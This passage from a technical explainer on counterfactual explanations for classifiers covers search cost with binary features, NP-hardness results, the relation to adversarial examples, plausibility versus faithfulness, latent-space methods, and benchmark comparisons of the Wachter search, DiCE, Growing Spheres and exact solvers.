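The prototype already draws the search towards another class, so the engineer can drop the prediction loss. The search then needs no gradient from the classifier, which cuts the number of predictions per step from 1,568 to one. It differentiates the engineer's own encoder instead and uses the remaining prediction to check whether the class has changed.

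The next table shows the results with gradient access. IM1 and IM2 are plausibility scores that the paper introduced, and lower is better for both. IM1 is the error of an autoencoder trained only on the target class in rebuilding the counterfactual, divided by the error of one trained only on the original class. A value below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like the target class than the original class. IM2 compares the counterfactual as rebuilt by the target-class autoencoder with the version rebuilt by an autoencoder trained on all classes.

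| Data | Objective | Steps | Seconds | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Baseline | 2,752 | 2.68 | 2.07 | 0.765 |
| Tumours | Baseline plus prototype | 253 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.147 |
| Tumours | Prototype, no prediction loss | 182 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.141 |
| Digits | Baseline | 5,158 | 13.06 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Digits | Baseline plus prototype | 835 | 3.06 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Digits | Prototype, no prediction loss | 777 | 1.93 | 1.10 | 0.110 |

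With query-only access to the digit classifier, 100 steps without the prediction loss took 0.53 seconds, about a hundredth of the time with numerical gradients. At that speed, 777 steps would take about four seconds, compared with the extrapolated 47 minutes. The search is faster because it needs fewer steps and each step takes less time.

Another variant adds a penalty to the baseline for images that a general autoencoder rebuilds badly. This cut the average search time per digit from 13.06 to 8.40 seconds, but the saving varied widely. The penalty discourages unrealistic images but doesn't direct the search towards any particular class.

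The prototypes improved the plausibility scores on both datasets, but on the digits IM1 stayed above 1, meaning that on average those counterfactuals still resembled the original digit slightly more than the new one. The baseline gave the sparsest counterfactuals, as expected, because it minimised only the prediction loss and distance. A prototype search therefore optimises a somewhat different objective from the 2017 method, and its counterfactual may not be the nearest.

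It also needs data. A lender has plenty of past applications, but an outside auditor might have none, or only a sample from a different population. An auditor with 10,000 suitable records would need 10,000 predictions to label them, but could then reuse the labels for every explanation. A single search with numerical gradients could take 600,000 predictions on 30 features.

### Binary features and the number of runs

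With numerical gradients, computation grows in proportion to d, the number of features. Binary features can make it grow exponentially, because clamping b of them takes one run for each combination of values, or 2ᵇ runs. Wachter and colleagues clamped race, which took two runs per student.

| Binary features | Runs | Time at 2.68 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 46 minutes |
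| 20 | 1,048,576 | 33 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 91 years |

The times assume the speed of the tumour baseline with gradient access and are meant to give a sense of scale. The number of runs grows faster when features have more than two categories. For example, three features with four, five and six categories need 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 runs. Slack and colleagues left categorical features out of their tests of the Wachter method because handling them was "very computationally expensive".

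Clamping multiplies the number of predictions that numerical gradients require. Suppose 10 of an applicant's 30 features are binary and the auditor can only query the model. Each run has 20 free features and needs 40 predictions per step. With 10,000 steps in each of 1,024 runs, one explanation takes about 410 million predictions. Treating all 30 features as continuous would take 600,000.

An engineer can often skip most of the combinations without missing the nearest counterfactual, because each switch adds a fixed amount to the distance. Suppose every switch adds at least 2 and the search has already found a counterfactual at a distance of 5. Three or more switches would add at least 6, so no combination with that many can be nearer. With ten binary features, that leaves 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs out of 1,024. With thirty, it leaves 466 out of more than a billion. It therefore helps to begin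 with the combinations that need the fewest switches. The number of runs still grows exponentially in the worst case, which can occur when switches add little distance or no early run finds a counterfactual.

Van Looveren and Klaise avoid the separate runs by giving each category a position on a number line. Categories are close together if the model treats them similarly, or if people in them have similar values for other features. The search moves along the line and converts its position to the nearest category before querying the model. In census data, this method arranged levels of education in a sensible order. Each categorical feature adds one variable to a single search instead of multiplying the number of runs, but the search can miss a better combination.

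### Finding the true minimum

Clamping, one way of handling categories, requires trying many combinations. For many kinds of model, complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can find the best combination efficiently in every case. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney review the known results and prove new ones in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, published in January 2026.

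An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, which is written P ≠ NP.

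An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance if the model is a perceptron (a linear score with a cut-off), a decision tree or a monotonic model, in which raising a feature never lowers the output. The same problem is NP-complete for nearest-neighbour classifiers with binary inputs and for neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It is at least as hard for sums of decision trees.

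A single tree is easy to search because each leaf corresponds to a short list of conditions. The algorithm calculates the smallest change that satisfies each approving leaf's conditions and picks the smallest of these. With a forest, it has to consider combinations of one leaf from each tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, although many include leaves whose conditions contradict one another.

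For a perceptron with binary features, the closest counterfactual is easy to find if every switch adds the same distance, since the algorithm can switch the features with the largest helpful effects until the score passes the cut-off. If the switches add different distances, as they do after scaling, finding the set with the smallest total distance becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, though solvers usually handle it well in practice. The difficulty of exact search for a linear model therefore comes from the categorical features, which is also why Russell needed a mixed-integer solver.

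Even guaranteeing a counterfactual close to the nearest one is hard for ReLU networks under the L1 distance. An earlier theorem cited in the review shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest distance, where n is the number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

Artelt and colleagues prove a stronger result about the weighted objective, which is the prediction loss plus the distance penalty. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 2ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary inputs and a squared-error loss.

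The proof starts from *3-SAT*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Artelt and colleagues turn any such list into a small network that outputs 0 if its input satisfies every condition and at least M otherwise. They set the target to 0 and choose a large M based on the largest possible distance and the approximation factor. For example, if the largest distance is 20 and the factor is 1,000, M is about 142.4. An input that misses the target then has an objective value of at least 142.4², or about 20,280, while one that hits it has a value of at most 20. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum would have to hit the target whenever that was possible, and so would solve 3-SAT.

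In the construction, it is hard to find any input that reaches the target, not just the nearest one. For a lender's model, finding a valid input is normally easy, because the data of any approved applicant will do. If there are d binary features and each counts as one change, the approved applicant's data differs from the refused applicant's in at most d places. The nearest counterfactual differs in at least one, so the approved applicant's data is at most d times as far away. The enormous factor in the theorem therefore does not apply to a lender who has such an example, though finding the nearest counterfactual remains NP-complete for ReLU networks.

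These are also worst-case results, proved with networks built to be difficult to search. A network trained on loan data may be much easier to search, and Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases. Their new theorems cover only binary inputs, and they describe the complexity for continuous features as largely unexplored. The original law-school and diabetes searches used continuous features, apart from race, so the theorems do not establish how hard those searches were.

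A local search avoids the exponential running time because the engineer fixes the number of runs, λ values and steps in advance. Its running time is then proportional to the time needed to compute a gradient, which grows at most in proportion to d times the time needed for a prediction. If P ≠ NP, a search this fast cannot find the true minimum for every ReLU network with binary inputs. It returns the best point it has reached, without proving that no nearer counterfactual exists.

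## Why the nearest answer can fail as an explanation when inputs have many features

Even when the search finds the nearest photograph or scanned digit that changes the decision, it usually looks just like the original, so a person learns nothing from it about why the model decided as it did. Wachter and colleagues recognised this in 2017. Their search runs efficiently even on very large image networks, but there it finds *adversarial perturbations*, the small alterations that make a classifier mislabel a picture. Their paper describes the smallest such alteration as "a counterfactual by a different name".

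The altered images seem to lie slightly outside what Wachter and colleagues call the "space of real-images". They concluded that being a possible input matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close. They wanted more research into what real images have in common before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers. They also observed that most attacks make small changes to many pixels, whereas an explanation should change only a few. A linear score shows why the L1 distance often can't solve this problem.

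### One large change or many tiny ones

In the loan example, L1 put the whole change on income because income had the largest effect per MAD. In an image, hundreds of pixels may have about the same effect. Suppose a score is linear in d pixels, each of which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and adds w to the score over that range. To close a gap of g, the changes δ₁ to δ_d must satisfy

w(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_d) = g

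If no pixel moves the wrong way, the sum in brackets equals the L1 distance, so that distance is g/w however many pixels there are. With w = 0.05 and g = 0.5, the total change is 10 units. The L1 distance is the same whether the search moves ten pixels from black to white or all 784 pixels of a small image by about 0.013 each, so the penalty does not favor changing fewer pixels.

The starting point and the optimiser then determine which answer the search returns. When the search starts from the original image, all 784 slopes are equal, so each gradient step moves every pixel by the same amount. Soft-thresholding also shrinks every change equally. The search ends with 784 changes of about three grey levels each, on a scale of 0 to 255.

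If a linear model gives each of d pixels the same weight w, and its score must rise by g to change the prediction, the L2 distance is smallest only when every pixel moves by g/(dw). This gives a distance of g/(w√d). The L1 distance is the same whether the change is spread evenly or made to one pixel, but the L2 distance favours the even spread, which is invisible when there are many pixels.

| Pixels | L1 distance | Smallest L2 distance | Change per pixel if all move equally |
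|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 784 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.013 |
| 150,528 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.00007 |

Exactly equal weights are an extreme case. If a few pixels had slightly larger effects, the exact L1 solution would change those first. But a pixel can't go beyond white, so with effects of around 0.05 the search would still have to change about ten of them. The result would be a digit with ten white specks, a sparse change that explains little. Wachter and colleagues cite an attack that changes only one pixel. A counterfactual such as "£12,000 more income" helps an applicant because income means something to her, unlike the brightness of a single pixel.

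The distance also adds up the change in each feature separately, so it doesn't depend on which values usually occur together. In real data, neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to have similar brightness, and applicants aged 22 don't have 20 years of employment. The number of feature pairs that could be related in this way grows quickly, from 3 pairs with 3 features to 435 with 30 features and 306,936 with 784 pixels. A counterfactual can keep every feature within its normal range and still break many of these relationships.

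### Counterfactual search and adversarial attacks

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* compares the search with two well-known attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted loss plus a distance, so its objective has the same form as the one from 2017. DeepFool treats the score as linear near the input, moves straight to the decision boundary and repeats this until the label changes. If **w** is the list of effects, its step for a gap of g is

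change = g**w** / ‖**w**‖²

For the loan applicant, this step would add £9,600 to her income and £1,200 to her savings, the same change that the squared L2 distance gave earlier. With that distance, the counterfactual search approaches DeepFool's answer as the weight on the prediction loss grows.

The paper tested the similarity on census, criminal-justice and German credit data, using logistic regression and neural networks. One test ranked the features by how each method had changed them, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On the census data, the correlations between the counterfactual search and the two attacks were 0.92 to 0.95. For the neural network on the criminal-justice data, they were 0.93 and 0.97.

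All these experiments used L2 distance. With a linear score, only one point is nearest under L2, so any two methods that find it must agree. Under the original L1 distance, the counterfactual would change only the loan applicant's income. The datasets were also ordinary tables, so the experiments can't show what happens as the number of features grows.

If the mathematics is the same, something else must distinguish an explanation from an attack. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they differ in what the changed quantities mean, and that explaining deep networks will require interpreting their hidden layers. Freiesleben, whose view *Counterfactual Training* summarises, considers a counterfactual adversarial only if the model misclassifies it. A handwritten 9 with a faint pattern over it is still a 9, so a model that classifies it as a 7 is wrong. This test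 is much harder to apply to a loan, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid it on a higher income.

### Input size and vulnerability

The table of distances keeps w at 0.05 as the image grows, but in real networks the weights usually shrink. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, d, which keeps the signal at a similar strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√d. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that helps, the score moves by d × ε × w, which is proportional to ε√d. The change needed per pixel therefore falls as 1/√d, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

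In the example, w falls from 0.05 to 0.0036 as the image grows from 784 values to 150,528. The L1 distance rises from 10 to 139, while the smallest L2 distance stays at 0.36. The change per pixel falls from 0.013 to 0.0009, about a quarter of a grey level. The nearest counterfactual for a large image can therefore be further away in L1 distance but harder to see.

Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 784 pixels moved by 0.013 in a random direction, the score would typically change by 0.018, whereas the attack changes it by 0.5. A classifier can therefore handle noisy images well and still be easy to fool.

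Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for a broad class of networks before training, then tested whether it held after training. They enlarged colour photographs from 32 pixels on each side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute slopes grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to fool. The largest images had 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, so the theory predicts a sum eight times as large.

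Copying pixels adds no information, so this experiment suggests that the problem comes from the networks rather than the pictures. Training on attacked images may be a remedy, since it weakened and eventually removed the link between image size and vulnerability, although accuracy began to fall at about that point. Vulnerability therefore seems to grow with image size because of ordinary training, rather than as an inevitable result of having many features.

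*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) kept the image at 150,528 values and varied the number of dimensions in which the perturbation could move. In the equal-weights example, if only 32 of the 784 pixels can change, each has to move by 0.31 instead of 0.013, and the smallest L2 distance becomes five times as large. Restricting the directions of change makes the change visible, and the main repair for image counterfactuals uses the same idea.

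### Plausible or faithful

Comparing methods requires a measure of how realistic their counterfactuals are. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could have come from the real data of the target class, and *faithful* if it fits what the model has learned about that class. The two can differ greatly when the model has learned the class badly.

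The implausibility of a counterfactual is measured as its average distance from real examples of the target class. Its unfaithfulness is its average distance from generated inputs that the model associates with that class. To generate each one, the software starts from a random input and changes it over 500 steps to raise the model's raw score for the class, adding a little noise at each step. For images, both measures use a structural comparison of two pictures instead of a pixel-by-pixel distance.

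One experiment used the MNIST digits and a small network with 95% accuracy. In each of ten runs, Altmeyer and colleagues drew 100 digits and target classes at random. They compared five methods. One of them, which changes only about 1% of the pixels, reached the target class for just 4% of the digits. The other four were:

- a search in the style of Wachter and colleagues;
- REVISE, which searches the compressed representation of an autoencoder;
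- ECCCo, their own method, which adds penalties to the objective so that the counterfactual has a high raw score for the target class and leaves the model less uncertain;
- ECCCo+, which limits ECCCo to the main directions in which the data vary.

| Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness | L1 change | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-style search | 0.344 | 0.247 | 39.8 | 100% |
| REVISE | 0.301 | 0.248 | 224.0 | 86% |
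| ECCCo | 0.420 | 0.243 | 131.4 | 100% |
| ECCCo+ | 0.306 | 0.246 | 175.9 | 100% |

The first two columns cover only valid counterfactuals, and the other two cover all of them. Lower is better for implausibility and unfaithfulness.

The 2017-style search always reached the target and made the smallest changes in this table. Its L1 change averaged 0.05 per pixel, or 2.5% of the range from −1 to 1, but it changed every pixel. This may be partly due to the optimiser, since plain gradient descent rarely returns a feature to exactly its original value. In an example that turns a 9 into a 7, the search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, while REVISE's image looked much more plausible.

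It is hard to say how much a difference of 0.043 in implausibility matters, because two real sevens also differ and even a perfect counterfactual would score above zero. The experiment may also make the 2017-style search look better than it is. Altmeyer and colleagues ran every search until the gradient was close to zero, because stopping at a probability of 0.5 leaves the counterfactual near the decision boundary, where they expect it to be implausible. Closeness and plausibility can conflict with any number of features. On tabular credit data, for example, REVISE reduced implausibility from 0.95 to 0.63 for an ensemble of ordinary networks.

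Altmeyer and colleagues don't think plausibility should come first. Every valid counterfactual correctly describes the model's behavior, even one that looks like noise. If a faint pattern makes a classifier label an image a 7, an auditor needs to know that, and a tidy picture of a 7 could hide it. Their results on California housing data support this, because their method, ECCCo, gave realistic counterfactuals only when the model had learned a realistic picture of the class. With ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were less plausible than those of the 2017-style search, scoring 1.94 against 1.13, where lower is more plausible. With networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, ECCCo's were more plausible, at 0.69 against 0.99.

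The evidence that realistic counterfactuals are less faithful is weaker. On the digits, REVISE and the 2017-style search had almost the same unfaithfulness. On the housing data, with the networks that had learned to generate data, REVISE was more faithful, with an unfaithfulness of 1.39 against 1.71. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo raises the same raw score that the software raises to generate the comparison inputs.

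*Looking in the mirror* (2025) defines faithfulness differently for images. It treats a classifier as having learned a set of internal features and the boundaries between classes, and calls a counterfactual faithful if it corresponds to both, so crossing a boundary is not enough.

A correct counterfactual can also reveal very little about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the functions that agree with the model's prediction for one person. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity is roughly the ability to fit random labels. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

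Suppose the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.4 per MAD. If a counterfactual has a score of 0, everyone within half a MAD of it must score at least −0.2. Without the guarantee, the score could drop to any level a tiny distance away. Models that are easy to fool have steep slopes, so their guarantees would cover only a small region around each counterfactual. A proof that no nearer counterfactual exists would also help, because it would show that every input closer to the original gets the same decision, but a gradient search can't provide one.

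An auditor looking for weaknesses in a model should therefore accept implausible counterfactuals, and probably collect many of them. An applicant who wants advice needs a plausible one, because she has to make the changes it describes.

### Searching in a latent space

The usual way to get plausible counterfactuals is to let the search move only among inputs that a generative model can produce. A *variational autoencoder* is an autoencoder with an orderly *latent space*, the space of its compressed lists of numbers: positions between the encoded examples also tend to give realistic inputs. If z′ is a position in that space and D is the *decoder*, the part that rebuilds the input, the search minimises

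prediction loss of D(z′) + λ × distance from D(z′) to x

REVISE works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on data like the inputs to be explained.
2. Encode the original input to get the starting position z′.
3. Decode z′ and pass the result to the classifier.
4. Calculate the gradient of the objective back through the classifier and the decoder, and use it to move z′.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search converges.
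6. Decode the final z′ and check that the classifier assigns it to the target class.

A decoder trained to generate digits can't easily add a faint pattern to all 784 pixels. To change the classifier's output, the search has to alter a feature the decoder can generate, such as the loop of a 9.

The method can also reduce the number of predictions needed when the model can only be queried. With a latent space of 32 numbers, estimating the gradient by nudging each number takes 64 predictions per step, compared with 1,568 for nudging every pixel. Another method, C-CHVAE, avoids gradients by sampling positions around the encoded input, and it can hold chosen features fixed. The class prototypes described earlier also steer the search towards realistic inputs, but the search can still move freely in the original feature space.

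The first drawback of latent search is that it changes the input more. On the digits, REVISE's L1 change was 5.6 times that of the 2017-style search. The decoder rarely reproduces the original input exactly, so its output differs from the input before the search begins. REVISE also changed every pixel. On the credit data, its average L1 change was 4.54, against 1.20 for the 2017-style search. An applicant would have to change several times as much to follow the advice, although the result would look more like a real borrower.

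REVISE also fails more often. On the digits, 14% of its counterfactuals missed the target class. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, only 15% reached the target class for the same type of network, compared with 42% for the 2017-style search and 99% for ECCCo. The autoencoder rebuilt the digits well, so it does not seem to be the main reason for the failures there. Altmeyer and colleagues report better images from REVISE with larger steps, so better tuning might narrow these gaps.

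The result also depends on the autoencoder used to generate it. If a lender trains the autoencoder on past borrowers, the search will tend to avoid unusual but possible applicants. If the decoder can't produce a pattern that the lender's model responds to, the explanation will leave that pattern out. In either case, the explanation reflects both what the lender's model does and what the autoencoder can represent, and the applicant can't separate the two.

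A realistic result isn't necessarily an explanation either. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* also compares C-CHVAE with an attack that searches for realistic inputs the model misclassifies. The two methods have the same objective when they use the same generator and no features are held fixed. In the paper's tests, their rankings of the changed features correlated at 0.90 to 1.00. Searching the latent space rules out faint noise, but the classifier may still be wrong about the realistic image the search returns.

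*LeapFactual* (2025) explains why these searches can fail. An ordinary latent space mixes information about the class with everything else, such as handwriting style. The classes also occupy separate regions that together fill the space. A path from a 9 to a 7 may pass through the regions of other digits, cross areas where the gradient almost vanishes, and end far from the original. *LeapFactual* proposes a mapping between this space and one that separates class information from the rest, so that the search can change the class while preserving the style.

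Newer methods often use *diffusion models*, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested how image quality changed as its method and an earlier one, L-DVCE, pushed harder to change the classifier's answer. At any given success rate, the new method stayed closer to the original image. When L-DVCE changed the answer every time, its images became much less realistic, and the smiles it added to faces had glowing teeth. The new method's images stayed realistic even at the highest setting. Better generators can therefore greatly reduce what must be given up to keep images plausible, but the engineer still has to choose how much closeness to sacrifice for a higher success rate.

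### Training the model differently

If ordinary training makes models respond to faint patterns, the model's owner can also change the training and keep the simple search. *Counterfactual Training* does this by running counterfactual searches while the model learns. It compares the finished counterfactuals with real examples of the target class and adjusts the model so that the real ones score higher. It also saves inputs from early in each search, before any feature has changed much, and trains the model to still give them their original label. This second step resembles the training on attacked images that reduced the effect of image size.

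Across nine datasets, the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples of the target class fell by 16%. The largest reduction, 59%, was on artificial data arranged in circles. The distance fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets, did not fall on the fourth, and fell by 6% on MNIST. The models also became harder to fool.

In one test, the search could not change the top and bottom five rows of each digit, and counterfactuals for the newly trained model required changes 35% larger than those for the ordinary model. The paper's likely explanation is that the ordinary model had been vulnerable to adversarial changes that were smaller than plausible ones. A larger distance can therefore be a sign of a better model. Only whoever trains the model can use this retraining remedy, so an outside auditor still has to explain the model as it is.

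## Measured limits, and when another method is the better choice

In an ordinary data table, most features mean something to the person reading the explanation, so the practical questions are how often the search succeeds, how many features it changes and how long it takes. In November 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues measured all three on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. They explained up to 200 predictions per dataset, 3,755 in total, for two kinds of model: boosted trees built with XGBoost, and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units.

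They ran four methods on every prediction. The first was a Wachter-style search. The second was DiCE in its random-sampling mode, which afterwards moves changed features back towards their original values where it can. The third, Growing Spheres, samples points in wider and wider shells around the original input until one gets a different decision, then undoes unnecessary changes. The fourth, their own method, uses an exact solver to find which features have to change.

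| Model | Method | Valid results | Features changed (mean) | Seconds (mean) | Seconds (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Wachter-style search | 92.2% | 20.6 | 41.1 | 24.0 |
| Boosted trees | DiCE, sampling | 99.97% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Boosted trees | Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Boosted trees | Exact solver | 100% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| ReLU networks | Wachter-style search | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
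| ReLU networks | DiCE, sampling | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ReLU networks | Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 | 11.3 |
| ReLU networks | Exact solver | 100% | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The Wachter-style search was the least reliable method on both models and changed about ten times as many features as the solver. It was also the slowest on the trees, though Growing Spheres took longer on the networks. Tree times are processor time and network times are elapsed time, so they are comparable between methods but not between the two models.

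The set-up accounts for part of the slowness. The search needs a target class, so for each prediction it tried every other class with five values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000. This took 5 runs for a model with two classes, 50 for a model with 11, and about 16 on average over the 3,755 predictions. A single run took roughly 2.5 seconds on the trees and a quarter of a second on the networks. The solver and Growing Spheres could accept any change of class, but DiCE also had to try every target and still took less than half a second on average.

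### Where the search failed

The number of features doesn't predict where the search fails. These are the four datasets on which it succeeded least often, and two with many features on which it always succeeded.

| Dataset | Features | Valid on trees | Valid on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 5% | 5% |
| appendicitis | 7 | 94% | 55% |
| divorce | 54 | 73% | 59% |
| sonar | 60 | 74% | 60% |
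| spambase | 57 | 100% | 100% |
| promoters | 58 | 100% | 100% |

The nine-feature dataset threeOf9 accounts for 191 of the 294 failures on trees and 190 of the 398 on networks. Without it, the success rates would have been 97% and 94%. On each of the other 15 datasets, at least 93% of the results were valid. threeOf9 is not a hard dataset, since the solver could change each of its predictions by changing one feature.

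Ignatiev and colleagues don't explain these failures, but their check on the results suggests a cause. They rejected any counterfactual with a value outside the range seen in the data. The threeOf9 dataset has 512 rows, the number of combinations of nine yes-or-no features. If its features are all 0 or 1, every value starts at the edge of its range, and a search that overshoots by a thousandth in one feature fails the check. Clipping values to that range inside the search loop would prevent this kind of failure.

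### What the count of changes measures

The count of 20 changed features includes every difference from the original, however small, so some are probably artefacts of the optimiser.

The results for single datasets suggest another cause. Both models averaged nearly the same number of changes: 16.8 and 16.6 of 57 features on spambase, 40.7 and 40.4 of 58 on promoters, and 37.0 and 36.9 of 40 on texture. Boosted trees and a neural network are unlikely to need such similar numbers of changes. This version of the search starts from a real row of the target class, so both figures may mostly reflect how many values differ between that row and the original.

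The search from mlxtend also seems to have used no gradients, even on the networks. The library explainy wraps the same function and passes it the model, the data and λ, but no gradient. It also silences a warning that the search has exceeded its maximum number of function evaluations, a limit typical of optimisers that use only predictions. Such a search can become very slow on a table with many columns. In the GitHub post *I have a couple of questions about create_counterfactual*, a user reports waiting about 22 minutes for one counterfactual on a table with 75 columns. The user doesn't name the model or the computer, so this is only an anecdote.

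The comparison is therefore strong evidence against running this off-the-shelf version without cleaning up its results, but much weaker evidence about a gradient search with soft-thresholding, which it did not include. Ignatiev and colleagues also point out that the Wachter-style search does not minimise the number of changes, and they published no comparison of L1 distances.

### Other tests of the Wachter search

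With gradients, the search can be very fast. In 2021, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues timed 11 methods on several datasets with *CARLA*, their library for comparing counterfactual methods. Their version of the Wachter search follows gradients and minimises L1 distance, so it is closer to the original than the mlxtend version. The last column gives the average number of changes that proved unnecessary when the researchers restored each feature's original value separately.

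| Data | Model | Success | Seconds | Unnecessary changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 20 inputs | Logistic regression | 100% | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Census income, 20 inputs | Neural network | 50% | 15.72 | 4.5 |
| Credit, 11 inputs | Logistic regression | 100% | 0.01 | 6.1 |
| Credit, 11 inputs | Neural network | 100% | 0.02 | 6.6 |

On the census data, the search took about 500 times as long with the neural network as with logistic regression, although both had the same number of inputs. The failed searches may explain most of the difference. If half the searches failed after reaching the 30-second limit in rocelib's version and the rest finished almost at once, the average would be about 15 seconds. A mean runtime can therefore reflect the time limit more than the length of a typical successful search.

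Running times from different benchmarks are hard to compare even when the methods share a name. Growing Spheres took 0.01 seconds in this benchmark but 5.5 and 27.6 seconds in the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, who used the original code with 2,000 samples per shell.

On the credit data too, the Wachter search changed more than half of the inputs unnecessarily, while DiCE unnecessarily changed about 0.6 of an input on average. In the census data, the researchers had marked age, sex and race as fixed, but their version of the Wachter search had no way to enforce this and changed an average of nearly one of the three per counterfactual. An engineer can easily fix this by leaving those features out of the update.

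Some of the extra changes are far too large to be small residues of the search. In *DiCoFlex*, Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025) tested a Wachter baseline on five datasets about lending, income and marketing, with 9 to 23 features each. They counted a continuous feature as changed only if it moved by more than 5% of its range. The search still changed between 70% and 99% of the continuous features, depending on the dataset, and between 83% and 97% of its counterfactuals were valid.

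This baseline never changed a categorical feature on any dataset. In the census data, 8 of the 12 features are categorical, so every change had to come from the other four. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, had run their search once for each value of race. Treating categories as continuous numbers avoids the extra runs. DiCE does this after giving each category its own column, but according to Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), this adds many variables, increases computation and makes the counterfactuals less sparse.

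A baseline's name is therefore a poor guide to what a study tested. DiCE's gradient mode builds on the 2017 method. It keeps a weighted objective but uses a different loss and adds a reward for variety. REVISE also builds on the 2017 method, but searches in a latent space. Growing Spheres and DiCE's sampling mode share little with the 2017 search beyond the aim of finding a nearby input with a different decision.

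### Exact solvers

An exact solver replaces the step-by-step search with a logical question about the whole model, such as whether any values of these three features would change the decision if everything else stayed the same. Ignatiev and colleagues use such questions to shorten the list of changes:

1. Allow every feature to change.
2. Pick one feature, fix it at its original value, and ask the solver whether the decision can still change.
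3. If it can, leave that feature fixed. If not, allow it to change again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

At the end, the explanation needs every feature that is still free to change. The number of questions grows only linearly with the number of features, and in this stage it averaged 28 on the networks.

The solver needs a complete description of the model. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear. The solver therefore gives each unit a yes-or-no variable and treats the question as a mixed-integer programme. The networks in the study had 24 hidden units, so there were up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) patterns, but a good solver can rule out most of them without trying them.

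For the trees, the solver works with the intervals between the trees' split thresholds. The models had 50 trees per class, each at most three or four levels deep. Describing the largest model took 10,183 yes-or-no variables and 102,611 logical conditions. All 3,755 searches finished within the five-minute limit on both kinds of model, and the slowest on a network took 28 seconds.

The networks tested were small, with at most 1,121 weights, and all had hidden layers of the same size, so the results don't show how quickly search time grows with network size. There is little theoretical reason to expect exact search to scale well, because it is NP-complete on ReLU networks. The study tested nothing close to the size of an image classifier with many thousands of units.

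The solver's exact explanation may also not be the nearest one. Suppose the solver checks the loan applicant's income first. She could still get the loan on her present income by saving more, so the solver holds her income constant and then finds that her savings have to change. The explanation becomes £6,000 more in savings, at a scaled distance of 3, although £12,000 more income would have a distance of only 1.5. The solver might return a much larger rise in savings, because it checks only whether some value works. For ReLU networks, one further call to the solver can find the smallest sufficient change to the chosen features.

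The list isn't always the shortest possible either. DiCE found a counterfactual with fewer changes for 13% of the predictions on trees and 20% on networks. Finding all the shortest explanations takes far longer. On the trees, 428 of the 3,755 attempts to do so timed out, and one completed list had 17,697 explanations.

The solver adds a guarantee that covers more than one point. In a second stage, it works out which of the unchanged features must keep their present values for the new decision to hold. The rest can take any value. This was true of 58% of the features on the trees, but only 17% on the networks, or 22% after an extra step that moved the counterfactual further from the decision boundary. For example, an applicant could learn that £12,000 more income would get her the loan at any age, as long as her debts stayed the same. If she then took two years to raise her income, being older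 wouldn't change the decision, provided the lender still used the same model.

### Learned generators

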